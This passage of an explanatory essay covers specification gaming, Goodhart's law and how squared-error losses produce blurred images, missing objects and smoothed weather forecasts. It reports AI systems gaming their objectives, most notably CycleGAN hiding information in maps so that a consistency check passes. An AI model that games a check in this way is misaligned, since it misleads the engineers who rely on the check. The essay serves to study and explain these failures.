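# Specification gaming and badly chosen objectives, from blurred images to society-wide harm

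## Objectives, proxies and Goodhart's law

Specification gaming is behaviour that literally meets an objective but misses what the people who set it wanted. The term comes from research on machine learning, in which computer programs learn a task from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind had gathered around 60 examples by the time they published *Specification gaming* (2020), including a program that steered a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. Such gaming is one result of a wider problem. The objective a system pursues is usually a measurable stand-in for something people want but cannot easily measure, and the system can do well on the stand-in without achieving what people want.

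### How training works

Most current systems are neural networks. A network's parameters are a long list of numbers that determine its output for any given input. Some networks have trillions of parameters (Sohl-Dickstein, 2024, *Neural network training makes beautiful fractals*). The parameters typically start at random values, and training changes them step by step to improve the outputs.

To make "improve" precise, the designers write down an objective, a formula that turns the network's performance into a single number. At each step the computer runs the network on some data, calculates that number, and works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower it. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that improves the number. In Sohl-Dickstein's notation, the parameters θ become θ − ηg(θ), where g(θ) is the gradient, the list of how strongly the number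 responds to each parameter, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Training either minimises a number that measures error, which engineers call a loss, or maximises one that measures success, which they call a reward. Rudner and Toner (2021) treat the two terms as roughly equivalent in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a briefing for policymakers.

The training procedure contains no reference to the designers' purpose. It treats two settings of the parameters as equivalent if they give the same loss, however different their outputs look to a user. Training also makes changes that lower the loss even if they make the network less useful.

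This remains true even when a network has good information about what people want. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recalled once worrying that a robot told to clean up a room would clear away a carefully built house of cards because it lacked common sense. By 2024 a language model could answer correctly that the owner probably cared about the cards. Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, now worries that nobody has a reliable way to extract that knowledge and make it the target of training. She thinks asking the model directly is promising, but she showed a model reversing its answer to a moral question when she merely stopped asking for an explanation.

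### Intended goal, proxy and objective

Rudner and Toner give an everyday example that involves no computers. The leaders of a large organisation want employees to understand a topic such as safety procedures, which is the *intended goal*. Understanding is hard to measure but attendance is easy to count, so the leaders use attendance as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that takes the place of the goal. Once they require every team to attend a session each year, and check nothing else, attendance becomes the *objective*, the quantity people work to raise. Employees will probably attend but mostly ignore the session. At worst, poor training raises the risk of accidents.

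The proxy and the objective here are the same number. It is a proxy because it stands in for what the leaders want, and an objective because a person or system is working to increase it.

*Misspecification* is any mismatch between the objective and the intended goal that changes which behaviour scores best. A register that overcounts every team's attendance by two is inaccurate but not misspecified, because the ranking of teams stays the same. Counting signatures, whether or not the people who signed stayed, is a misspecification because it changes the ranking.

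*Specification gaming* is narrower. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a student who earns credit for correct homework by copying a classmate's answers, which meets the requirement but teaches the student nothing. They attribute the fault to how people specified the task, not to the learning algorithm, which has done what it is supposed to do. *Reward hacking* is the same behaviour in a system that was trained on a reward, or is seeking a reward or a test score. In Dragan's hypothetical example, human raters like an occasional emoji, and training on their ratings yields a chatbot that puts emojis in everything.

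Whether a solution is ingenious or a hack depends on what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues compare hacks with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished experts and proved pivotal. Like a hack, it was an unexpected way to score well, but AlphaGo's designers wanted the program to win. Krakovna and colleagues place hacks and ingenious solutions on a spectrum. They concede that they have no objective test for separating the two.

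Many bad outcomes result from misspecification without gaming. The catalogue *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), which Krakovna compiled, reserves the term "specification gaming" for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". That definition excludes a tool that Amazon developed for rating résumés. As Rudner and Toner describe the case, engineers trained the tool on the résumés of people whom Amazon had hired in the past, so it gave high ratings to similar candidates and marked down résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The tool reproduced the pattern in its data without exploiting a loophole, but that pattern was the wrong target. The same is true of a network that returns a blurred photograph because blur gives the lowest average error, and of an algorithm that predicts health-care costs accurately when the aim was to find the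 sickest patients.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law, the most familiar statement about proxies, began as a remark on monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks trying to control inflation increasingly used the quantity of money as an intermediate target. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far kept the most stable relationship with national income in cash terms. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 explained some of this, but the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

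At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, said that any statistical regularity economists had observed "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), published on a central-banking blog, he describes the comment as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He also explains why such regularities collapse. People affected by a target have an incentive to change their behaviour to meet it, and the authorities have an incentive to overlook the manipulation so that they can claim success.

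Goodhart watched a similar breakdown from inside the Bank a few years later. His memoir *Whither Now?* (1997) recounts how the British government elected in 1979 built its financial strategy around a target for £M3, a broad measure of the money supply, after the Bank had warned that its link with incomes was not reliable enough. When controls on bank expansion ended in the summer of 1980, £M3 rose by nearly 5% in a month, more than double the Bank's forecast. It kept growing fast, without a comparable surge in incomes. £M3 was still an accurate count of money, but it had lost its connection with what the government cared about. Steele (1999) points out more generally in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that such regularities can be genuine and still depend on the institutions in place when economists collected the data.

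The end of the controls partly explains that episode, so it is not clean evidence that targeting itself did the damage. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, reports more direct evidence from a 1985 cross-country study by Andersen. The study found that in each country the targeted measure of money related differently to the economy than the untargeted measures did. The paper takes this as a sign that private individuals responded to the targeting.

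The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from evaluating social programmes. His law, stated in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), is that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his cases was a teaching scheme in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught pupils the answers to test items. Campbell's law goes further than Goodhart's remark in claiming that the measured activity suffers as well as the indicator. In Texarkana, the scores stopped measuring achievement, and drilling answers took up lesson time that could have gone to teaching.

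Campbell presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, a year before the Sydney conference, and some writers think he has the better claim to priority.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the spread of audit in British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997). FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, traces the sentence to her discussion of examination performance: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her version is easier to remember than Goodhart's, and much stronger. Goodhart spoke of a tendency, and of a relationship between two quantities. Taken literally, Strathern's sentence means that no measure stays good once it is adopted as a target, yet many targets work tolerably well.

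### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The slogan does not explain why the relationship between a proxy and its objective breaks down. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when selecting for high values of an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. The team will get tall players, but many of them will be worse at basketball than you would expect from their height.

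The arithmetic is simple in the standard model, where the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Let the goal and the noise be independent and follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Variance measures how widely values spread. The expected goal value of an item is then its proxy score multiplied by the goal's share of the total variance:

expected goal value = proxy score × 1 / (1 + 1)

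An item that scores 3 on the proxy therefore has an expected goal value of 1.5, and the other 1.5 is, on average, luck. An item that scores 4 has an expected goal value of 2, so choosing the top scorer is still sensible, even though its score overstates its expected goal value. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable, since no proxy is exact. *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest variant to overcome, because anyone who knows how noisy the proxy is can correct for it in advance. Both can be right, since the gap is always there but is predictable in this model.

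*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Wind speed, for instance, has one relationship with height near the ground and another above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule learned near the ground fails for a machine placed high enough. Here the relationship itself changes. In other cases it is the same everywhere, but the model of it was too simple, and the omitted terms were too small to notice in the ordinary range.

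*Causal* Goodhart occurs when somebody intervenes on the proxy, or on something connected with it, without affecting the goal. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' grades by altering the records without teaching them anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could happen in a language model. Suppose informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model, a network trained on human judgements to predict which outputs people will prefer, may then learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Selecting answers by its scores produces longer answers that are no better.

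*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. In the usual example, which Manheim and Garrabrant describe as "supposed", the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. It can also happen without a payment, as long as the second party knows which metric the other side will use and can make the outcomes it prefers score well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not test this variant because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and it cautioned that its results might not hold for models that could.

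*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to an earlier version of the classification, objects that "adversarial" covers too much to be useful, and that the regressional effect does not resemble the original law. The second objection has some merit, because Goodhart was describing people who change their behaviour, while the regressional effect needs only random noise. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that their categories do not match the original formulations. Still, the regressional effect could also have played a part in the history Goodhart described. Central banks chose whichever measure of money had the steadiest record, and a steady record is partly luck, so some of the disappointment that followed would have come even if no banker or borrower had reacted to the target.

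### Why a high correlation is not enough

Designers usually check that a proxy agrees with the goal on the data they have, and often it agrees very well. But an optimiser seeks out the highest values of the proxy, and a strong correlation across all the data doesn't guarantee that the proxy and the goal agree there.

Suppose a school marks 1,000 exam scripts by machine. On 999 of them, with marks spread evenly from 0 to 100, the machine agrees exactly with a careful examiner. The last script is blank, but a fault makes the machine give it 101. The correlation between the machine's marks and the examiner's is still about 0.99, because one script in a thousand hardly affects it. Someone who draws ten scripts at random and keeps the one with the highest mark has a 1% chance of picking the blank script, while someone who searches all 1,000 is certain to pick it. The machine is equally accurate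 in both cases, but the second applies more optimisation pressure, meaning that it selects harder for a high score.

A powerful optimiser can also produce cases that were not in the original data. Manheim and Garrabrant observe that people usually learn how a complex system behaves by watching it while nobody is optimising it. Moderate selection stays near those familiar cases, but strong selection moves beyond them, which is the extremal variant again. The system's behaviour can change suddenly there, so mild optimisation may give no warning of the change.

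How badly a proxy fails under selection depends on how often very large errors occur. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) examine whether a proxy still correlates with the goal among the highest scorers when its error is independent of the goal. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the proxy further stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm. If both the goal and the error follow normal distributions, huge errors are so rare that the correlation among top scorers fades very slowly, and the proxy stays useful under heavy selection. If huge errors are more common than huge values of the goal, that correlation can turn negative.

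El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when a proxy has errors of the second kind. If the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, choosing anything narrower than the top 49% may be counter-productive. At 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, but few measures of anything people care about come close to that. Ordinary testing is also poorly suited to showing which kind of error a proxy has. An inspector who checked 100 of the school's 1,000 scripts at random would miss the blank one nine times out of ten.

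## Squared error and blurred images

Squared error is the default objective for networks that predict quantities, such as a temperature or the brightness of a pixel. The computer takes the difference between each predicted value and the true one, squares it, and averages the squares. An image is a grid of brightness values, so the same formula can score a predicted image against the real one. Networks trained this way often return blurred pictures. When several sharp pictures are consistent with the input, a blurred one has the lowest average squared error, so even a perfectly trained network would return it.

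### Why the best guess is an average

Suppose a network has to predict a number Y that the input does not fully determine. Let m be the conditional mean, which is the average of all the values Y could still take given the input, each weighted by its probability. If the network predicts some number a, its error splits into two parts:

Y − a = (Y − m) + (m − a)

Squaring this gives (Y − m)², (m − a)² and a cross term, 2(m − a)(Y − m). The cross term averages to zero, because Y falls above and below m by amounts that cancel out. What remains is

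average of (Y − a)² = variance of Y + (m − a)²

The variance is the spread that remains once the input is known, and no prediction can reduce it. The other term is zero only when a equals m, so the conditional mean is the only prediction that minimises squared error.

Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). A prediction of 0.5 is always off by 0.5, so its squared error is always 0.25. A prediction of 0 or 1 is right half the time and off by 1 the other half, so its squared error averages 0.5. Predicting mid-grey therefore gives a lower average squared error than predicting black or white, even though the pixel is never grey.

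The loss for a whole image averages over its pixels, so the best image is the pixel-by-pixel average of every image that is still possible. Suppose a picture contains a white vertical line, one pixel wide, on a black background, and the line is equally likely to be in any of ten neighbouring columns. The average image shows a band ten columns wide at a tenth of full brightness, and its squared errors add up to 0.9 in each row. For a sharp line in one of the ten columns, the total is 1.8 on average, because nine times out of ten the line is in the wrong column and two pixels are wrong. For a blank image, the total is 1. The sharp line therefore has the largest expected error, even though it is the only one of the three images that looks like the real picture.

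Squared error works well when the possible values form a bell-shaped curve, because the mean is then also the most likely value. Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015) point out in *Deep Multi-Scale Video Prediction Beyond Mean Square Error* that the loss is based on this assumption and works poorly when the possible values form separate clusters, since the mean may then fall in the empty space between them.

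### Predicting the next frame of a video

A network predicting video has many possible outcomes to average over, because a person in the picture may step left or right. Mathieu and colleagues trained networks on sports clips to predict the next frame from the previous four, then tested them on 378 videos from another collection. They scored only the moving areas, because a static background can be predicted by copying the previous frame.

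Their main score was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which is squared error turned upside down and put on a logarithmic scale:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀ (maximum brightness² / MSE)

Scores are in decibels, and higher is better. The network trained on squared error scored 27.6, while repeating the last frame unchanged scored 28.6, so the network's squared error was about a quarter higher. The gap widened for the second frame, which the network predicted using its own first prediction as input. The network scored 22.5 on that frame, and repeating the last frame scored 26.3.

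The derivation above cannot explain why repeating the last frame beat the network. Repeating the last frame is itself a prediction, and no prediction can have a lower squared error than the true conditional mean, so the network's output must have been far from that mean on the test videos. Mathieu and colleagues found it odd that training on squared error gave the worst results on a score based on squared error. The change of video collection may have contributed, but a network trained the same way on absolute error, the size of each difference, reached 28.7. The comparison is evidence that squared error was a poor training signal for this task. It does not measure the harm done by blur, because PSNR has no separate penalty for blur.

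Absolute error partly fixes the problem. The prediction that minimises it is the median, the middle value when all the possible values are in order. For the pixel that is 0 or 1 with equal chance, every prediction from 0 to 1 has the same average error of 0.5, so predicting black or white is no longer worse than predicting grey. But in the white line example, each column is black nine times out of ten, so its median is black and the picture that minimises absolute error has no line.

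Mathieu and colleagues also tried two losses designed for sharpness. One penalises errors in the contrast between neighbouring pixels, which blurring reduces. The other is an adversarial loss. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real frames from generated ones, and the first network, the generator, learns to produce frames that the discriminator classifies as real. If two sharp continuations are equally likely, their average is easy to identify as fake because no real frame looks like it, so the generator does better by producing one of the two. A combination of these losses with absolute error scored 31.5.

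Five years later, *A Review on Deep Learning Techniques for Video Prediction* (Oprea, Martinez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) reported that pixel-by-pixel losses give plausible results in predictable settings such as video games and synthetic scenes. In natural video, however, networks average the possible futures into a blur, especially over longer horizons, and lose details such as facial features and subtle movements. The review lists several fixes, including adversarial training and models that produce a range of futures, but concludes that this regression to the mean remained an open issue because most methods still relied on pixel-by-pixel losses.

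### Enlarging photographs

Research on enlarging photographs has compared squared error directly with human judgement. Software that enlarges a picture to four times its width and height must turn each pixel into sixteen, and many different textures fit the small version equally well. In *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network*, Ledig, Theis and colleagues (2016) trained one network, SRResNet, to minimise squared error. They trained another of the same design, SRGAN, with an adversarial loss and a comparison of image features instead of pixels. The features came from an existing object-recognition network.

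They then mixed the results at random with the output of older methods and the original photographs, and asked 26 people to rate the images from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The average ratings for a standard set of 100 photographs were as follows.

| Method | PSNR (decibels) | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (repeats each pixel) | 25.02 | 1.11 |
| Bicubic (smooth interpolation) | 25.94 | 1.47 |
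| SRCNN | 26.68 | 1.87 |
| SelfExSR | 26.83 | 1.89 |
| ESPCN | 27.02 | 2.01 |
| DRCN | 27.21 | 2.12 |
| SRResNet (squared error) | 27.58 | 2.29 |
| SRGAN (adversarial) | 25.16 | 3.56 |
| Original photograph | no error | 4.46 |

Across the first seven methods, human ratings rise with PSNR without exception. An engineer who had seen only those seven would have concluded that PSNR was an excellent proxy for what people like. But SRGAN has the best rating by a wide margin, even though its PSNR is barely above that of the crudest method in the table.

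SRGAN makes two changes to SRResNet, and Ledig and colleagues also tested each change separately on a smaller set of photographs. The rating was 2.98 with squared error alone, 3.15 with the feature comparison alone, 3.43 with squared error plus the adversarial loss, and 3.72 with the full SRGAN. As the rating rose, PSNR fell at each step, from 28.49 to 26.02.

The raters judged how good the pictures looked, so convincing fur or brickwork did not lower their ratings even if it was invented. Ledig and colleagues accept that the best loss depends on the application and warn that invented detail may be less suitable for medicine or surveillance. A viewer can tell that a blurred number plate is unreadable, but could mistake an invented number for the real one.

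### Accuracy against realism

These results suggest replacing squared error with a better measure of similarity. Researchers have proposed many, but Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that changing the measure cannot remove the conflict in general. They consider any task in which software restores an image from a damaged version that does not fully determine the original, and they distinguish distortion from perceptual quality. *Distortion* is the average difference between the restored image and the original, by whatever measure the engineer chooses. *Perceptual quality* is how natural the restored images look, regardless of whether they match their originals.

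They define perceptual quality through a test in which an observer sees an image and has to decide whether it is real or restored. The best possible observer succeeds with probability

½ + ½ × d

where d is the distance between two distributions, that of real images and that of restored ones. It runs from 0, when the two are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. At d = 0 the observer can only guess.

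Their example reduces an image to a single number that can be −1, 0 or 1. Suppose these values have probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%, and the software sees the number only after bell-shaped noise with a variance of 1 has been added. If the noisy reading is 0.5, the best answer by squared error is the conditional mean, about 0.34. An observer would immediately see that this is not a real signal, because the true signal never takes that value.

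If averaging is forbidden and only exactly right answers get credit, the best strategy is to return the most probable of the three values. With these probabilities, that value is always −1 or 1, even when the noisy reading is exactly 0. The software therefore never returns 0, although 0 is the truth a fifth of the time. Each answer is now a possible value, but the answers as a group still differ from the real signal. In images, the same strategy can fill a restored collection with whichever kind of picture is individually most likely.

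The general theorem concerns the best realism attainable within a given limit on distortion. In the notation of Blau and Michaeli,

P(D) = the smallest d among all methods whose average distortion is at most D

P(D) never increases as the limit D becomes looser, because a looser limit admits every method that a tighter one did. P(D) is also convex, so it falls most steeply where distortion is lowest. Once a method is close to the minimum distortion, even a small further gain in accuracy means giving up a lot of realism. This holds for every measure of distortion, although the conflict tends to be milder for measures that capture the content of an image instead of its pixels. In some settings, the conflict doesn't arise for a particular measure. If 0 never occurred in the example above, returning the most probable value would reproduce the real distribution exactly. But a slight change in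 the setting can bring the conflict back.

The theorem applies only at the limit of what is possible, so a poor method can still reduce distortion and produce better-looking images at the same time. When Blau and Michaeli compared 16 enlargement methods, they found that lower distortion went with better-looking images among methods far from the limit, but with worse-looking images among those close to it.

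The reversal fits extremal Goodhart, since PSNR was a useful guide while methods were crude and became misleading as they improved. Goodhart's law explains less about the blur itself, which arises because squared error is a poor measure of what viewers want. In the single-pixel example, grey had the lowest squared error before anyone adopted squared error as a target.

Blau and Michaeli also showed that perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum squared error. Software can achieve it by picking one of the possible originals at random, according to its probability, instead of averaging them. The squared error is then exactly twice the minimum. For the black-or-white pixel, it is 0.5 for a random choice and 0.25 for grey. For the white line, it is 1.8 for a random column and 0.9 for the smear.

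### How small objects vanish

Training with squared error can also make a network omit things that are plainly visible in the input. Autoencoders are networks that compress an image into a short internal code and then rebuild the image from it. If the code can't hold everything, training keeps whatever reduces the loss most, and keeping a small object reduces it very little.

Suppose an image measures 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 in all, and contains a white ball of 9 pixels on a black floor. Erasing the ball makes each of the 9 pixels wrong by 1, so the loss is

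9 × 1² / 4,096 ≈ 0.0022

An error of 5% of full brightness in every pixel gives a mean squared error of 0.05², or 0.0025. By this measure, that error is worse than leaving the ball out of the image. A person might not notice the change in brightness, but a robot sent to pick up the ball could not do its job if the ball were missing from the image.

Absolute error makes the problem worse because, unlike squared error, it gives large local errors no extra weight. Erasing the ball still adds about 0.0022 to the loss, but the 5% brightness error now adds 0.05, more than twenty times as much as erasing the ball.

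*Representation Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016), describes an autoencoder for a robotics task that failed to reproduce a ping-pong ball. It also describes a network that learned to draw a model of a human head from a chosen angle. When trained on squared error alone, the network left out the ears, because they differ little in brightness from the skin around them. Adding an adversarial loss restored the ears. Ears have a distinctive shape and are always in the same place, so a discriminator can easily learn that a head without them is fake.

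A discriminator can restore a missing detail only if that detail appears regularly in real images. It can learn that every head has ears, but it has no similar pattern to use when a ball is missing from a picture of a floor, if many real floors are empty. An engineer who knows that the ball matters can give its pixels more weight in the loss, which adds a part of the intended goal that the original objective left out.

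### A fork in the road

The same mathematics applies when a network's output controls a machine. Henning (2025), in *Why an MSE Loss Might Make Your Self-Driving Car Crash*, noticed that most researchers who trained networks to predict steering angles used squared error. These networks learn from front-camera images and the angles that human drivers chose. Where a lane splits, some drivers go left and others right, and squared error trains the network to predict the mean of their choices, which points between the two lanes.

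If half the drivers steer 10 degrees left into one lane and half steer 10 degrees right into another, the best prediction by squared error is 0 degrees. Its average squared error is 100, compared with 200 for predicting either lane's angle, which is wrong by 20 degrees half the time. The loss contains no information about where the road is, so it doesn't penalize an angle for leading off the road.

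Forks are also rare, like the pixels of the ball. If one picture in 1,000 shows a fork, the errors there add only 0.1 squared degrees to the average loss, while an error of 1 degree on every ordinary picture would add about 1. So a network can have a very low loss and still steer between the lanes at every fork. A viewer can see that a photograph is blurred, but nothing about a steering angle of 0 degrees reveals that it is the average of two incompatible choices.

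Henning's example is a hypothetical accident that illustrates the mathematics. He acknowledges that relying on a single predicted angle would be unwise in a real car, and that navigation goals, lane detection and planning can all reduce the risk. For example, a car that is given its route need not average over both branches. But he objects that these safeguards compensate for a poor choice of loss without correcting it.

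### When the repair fails

An adversarial loss makes pictures sharp by training the generator to produce pictures that a discriminator can't tell from a collection of real ones, whereas squared error compares each picture with one particular original. A picture can pass the discriminator's test and still be wrong about what was in front of the camera, so Mathieu and colleagues kept a pixel-by-pixel loss alongside the adversarial one. They found that training on the adversarial loss alone could be unstable, because the generator can produce frames that the discriminator misclassifies but that aren't close to the true frame.

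CycleGAN, a method from 2017 for translating one kind of image into another, cannot use that safeguard. It learns from two collections with no matching pairs, such as aerial photographs and maps of different places, so there is no correct map to compare with each translated photograph. One network, F, turns photographs into maps, and another, G, turns maps into photographs. Discriminators check that the results look authentic. That alone would allow F to turn a photograph of one town into a convincing map of another, so the designers added a cycle-consistency loss:

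‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

Here x is a photograph, y is a map, and the vertical bars stand for the size of the difference. A photograph converted to a map and back should match the original. The designers hoped this requirement would force F to record the contents of the photograph in the map's streets and buildings.

Chu and colleagues (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained the system on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps and found that it met the requirement by hiding information in the maps. The flat colours of a map don't show the fine detail of a photograph, so F encoded that detail as tiny, rapid variations between pixels, almost invisible to people, and G used them to rebuild the photograph. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the networks were meant to learn things like "this cluster of pixels represents a building", but the hidden signal let them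 satisfy the loss without doing so.

This is specification gaming, unlike the blurred images, because the networks found a loophole. The reconstructed photographs were also a misleading check, since their accuracy would have led an engineer to think that the maps recorded the scene properly. Chu and colleagues add that the hidden channel makes CycleGAN especially vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which somebody makes tiny changes to an image to alter a network's output.

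In medicine, such failures can change a diagnosis. Hospitals produce several kinds of brain scan, and software that converts one kind into another could save a patient a second scan. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen and colleagues (2018) trained networks to do this, varying the share of target scans with tumours from 0% to 100%. They trained 11 models with each of three methods: plain absolute error, an adversarial method that learns from matched pairs, and CycleGAN. They then translated the same 300 new scans, 53% of which showed a tumour, and used a classifier to count the tumours in the results.

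With CycleGAN, the share of translated scans that the classifier marked as having tumours rose as tumours became more common in the target collection. A faithful translation would have left the share at 53% whatever that collection contained. The adversarial loss encourages this change because the discriminator compares the translated scans with the target collection. Adding tumours to healthy brains makes the results look more authentic if nearly every scan in that collection shows a tumour, and erasing tumours has the same effect if none of the scans show one.

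Absolute error was the least affected method, with a high error rate only when the target collection contained no tumours. This kind of loss makes photographs dull, but it was the safer choice here because it tied each output to a particular patient. The most extreme collections in the experiment were deliberately exaggerated, so they show the direction of the bias better than its likely size in a hospital.

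Later work found related problems in more ordinary conditions. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of research on cancer imaging, found that learning from matched pairs was more stable but probably still produced some invented features. It recommends an additional loss over the areas experts have marked, which is similar to giving the ball's pixels extra weight. *Cross-modal tumor segmentation using generative blending augmentation and self training* (2023) used CycleGAN on scans of vestibular schwannoma, a tumour of the nerve between the inner ear and the brain. The translated tumours had altered features and weaker contrast than real ones, and their appearance changed when the system was retrained with identical settings.

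### Why diffusion models give sharp images

Many current image generators are diffusion models. These also learn by minimising squared error, but they produce sharp pictures because of how they use the network's predictions.

During training, the computer adds random noise of a known strength to a real image and has the network predict the clean image. Many systems predict the noise instead, which is equivalent because subtracting the noise from the noisy image leaves the clean one. Squared error measures the mistake, and training covers every noise strength from faint to overwhelming. The derivation still applies, so the best prediction is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, which is blurry when the noise is heavy.

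If a system stopped after one prediction, its output would be a blurred average of the possible images. Fleuret's university lecture *Denoising autoencoders* illustrates this problem with points along a circle that has a gap in it. A noisy point near the gap could have come from either end. A network trained on squared error moves it to the middle of the gap, where there were no original points. Fleuret suggests using an adversarial loss or a method that draws one of the possible originals at random.

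A diffusion model does something close to the random draw, but in many small steps. It starts from pure noise and predicts the clean image. It then moves only part of the way towards that prediction, which leaves an image with slightly less noise, and predicts again. Each step rules out some of the possible images, so the next prediction averages over a narrower set. By the end, the remaining images are nearly identical, so their average is sharp.

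The black-or-white pixel shows the process in miniature. If a pixel has the noisy value y, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ (a measure of its typical size), the conditional mean is

predicted value = 1 / (1 + e^(−(y − 0.5)/σ²))

Suppose the process starts at a noise level of 2 with a value of 1.5. At each step, the system halves the noise by moving the value halfway towards the prediction.

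| Noise level σ | Current value | Predicted clean value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 0.125 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The first prediction is nearly mid-grey, as expected from the derivation, and the last is white. Every prediction is the best possible by squared error. If the process had started at −0.5, the predictions would have mirrored these and ended at black. The random starting noise therefore determines the outcome, and over many runs half the pixels come out white and half black, as in the real images. Real systems take smaller steps and start from much stronger noise, but work on the same principle.

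A single run still has the higher squared error that Blau and Michaeli calculated. If the model chooses black or white at random, its average squared error against the true pixel is 0.5, twice that of grey. When a diffusion model enlarges a photograph, the sharp detail it adds is one guess among many, and different starting noise gives different detail. Averaging the results of many runs, pixel by pixel, would bring back the blur.

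## Squared error in weather forecasting

Weather services have long forecast by simulation, in which a computer starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and solves physical equations to work out what happens next. Neural networks that learn from past weather now match or beat these simulations on many standard scores and cost far less to run. One of the first was Google DeepMind's *GraphCast* (2022). Like most early models of its kind, it learned by minimising squared error, and its forecasts are blurred for the same reason as the photographs. The blur is more serious here because people use such forecasts to decide whether to evacuate a coast.

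GraphCast covers the globe with a grid of points a quarter of a degree apart, or about 28 km at the equator. From the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, it predicts temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities six hours ahead, about 86 million numbers in all. It then uses this output to predict the next six hours, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. The training data come mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The loss is a weighted average of the squared errors over all points and quantities, and late in training it covers forecasts of up to three days.

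### The double penalty

Suppose a storm will drop 50 mm of rain on one of five neighbouring grid cells, each equally likely to be hit, and leave the other four dry. The table shows the sum of the squared errors over the five cells.

| Forecast | Total squared error | Highest rainfall on the map |
|---|---|---|
| 50 mm in the right cell | 0 | 50 mm |
| 50 mm in a wrong cell | 5,000 | 50 mm |
| No rain anywhere | 2,500 | 0 mm |
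| 10 mm in every cell | 2,000 | 10 mm |

Forecasting a full-strength storm in the wrong cell adds 2,500 to the squared error for the rain that fell where the forecast was dry, and another 2,500 for the forecast rain that never came. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Forecasting no storm gives half the error. As with the white line, picking one position at random has twice the expected error of spreading the rain evenly, here 4,000 against 2,000. The map with the lowest expected error shows no more than 10 mm in any cell, even though 50 mm is certain to fall in one of them.

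This pattern has appeared in real rainfall forecasts from AIFS Single, ECMWF's own network, which also learned from squared error. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) compared an early version's forecasts with measurements from European weather stations and found that it forecast less than 1 mm of rain too often and more than 10 mm too rarely. Averaging was not the only cause, since the revised version largely removed the excess drizzle with the same loss function, mainly by preventing the network from predicting negative rainfall.

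### Why forecasts grow smoother with time

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, worked out how much smoothing squared error rewards. Take a quantity that varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Let σ be the standard deviation of the forecasts, which measures how boldly they depart from the average, and let ρ be their correlation with the truth. Then

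average squared error = σ² + 1 − 2σρ

The squared error is lowest when σ equals ρ. If the correlation is 0.9, the best forecast by this measure keeps 90% of the natural variation. If the correlation is 0.5, a forecast with half the natural variation has an error of 0.75, while one with all of it has an error of 1, no better than predicting the average every time.

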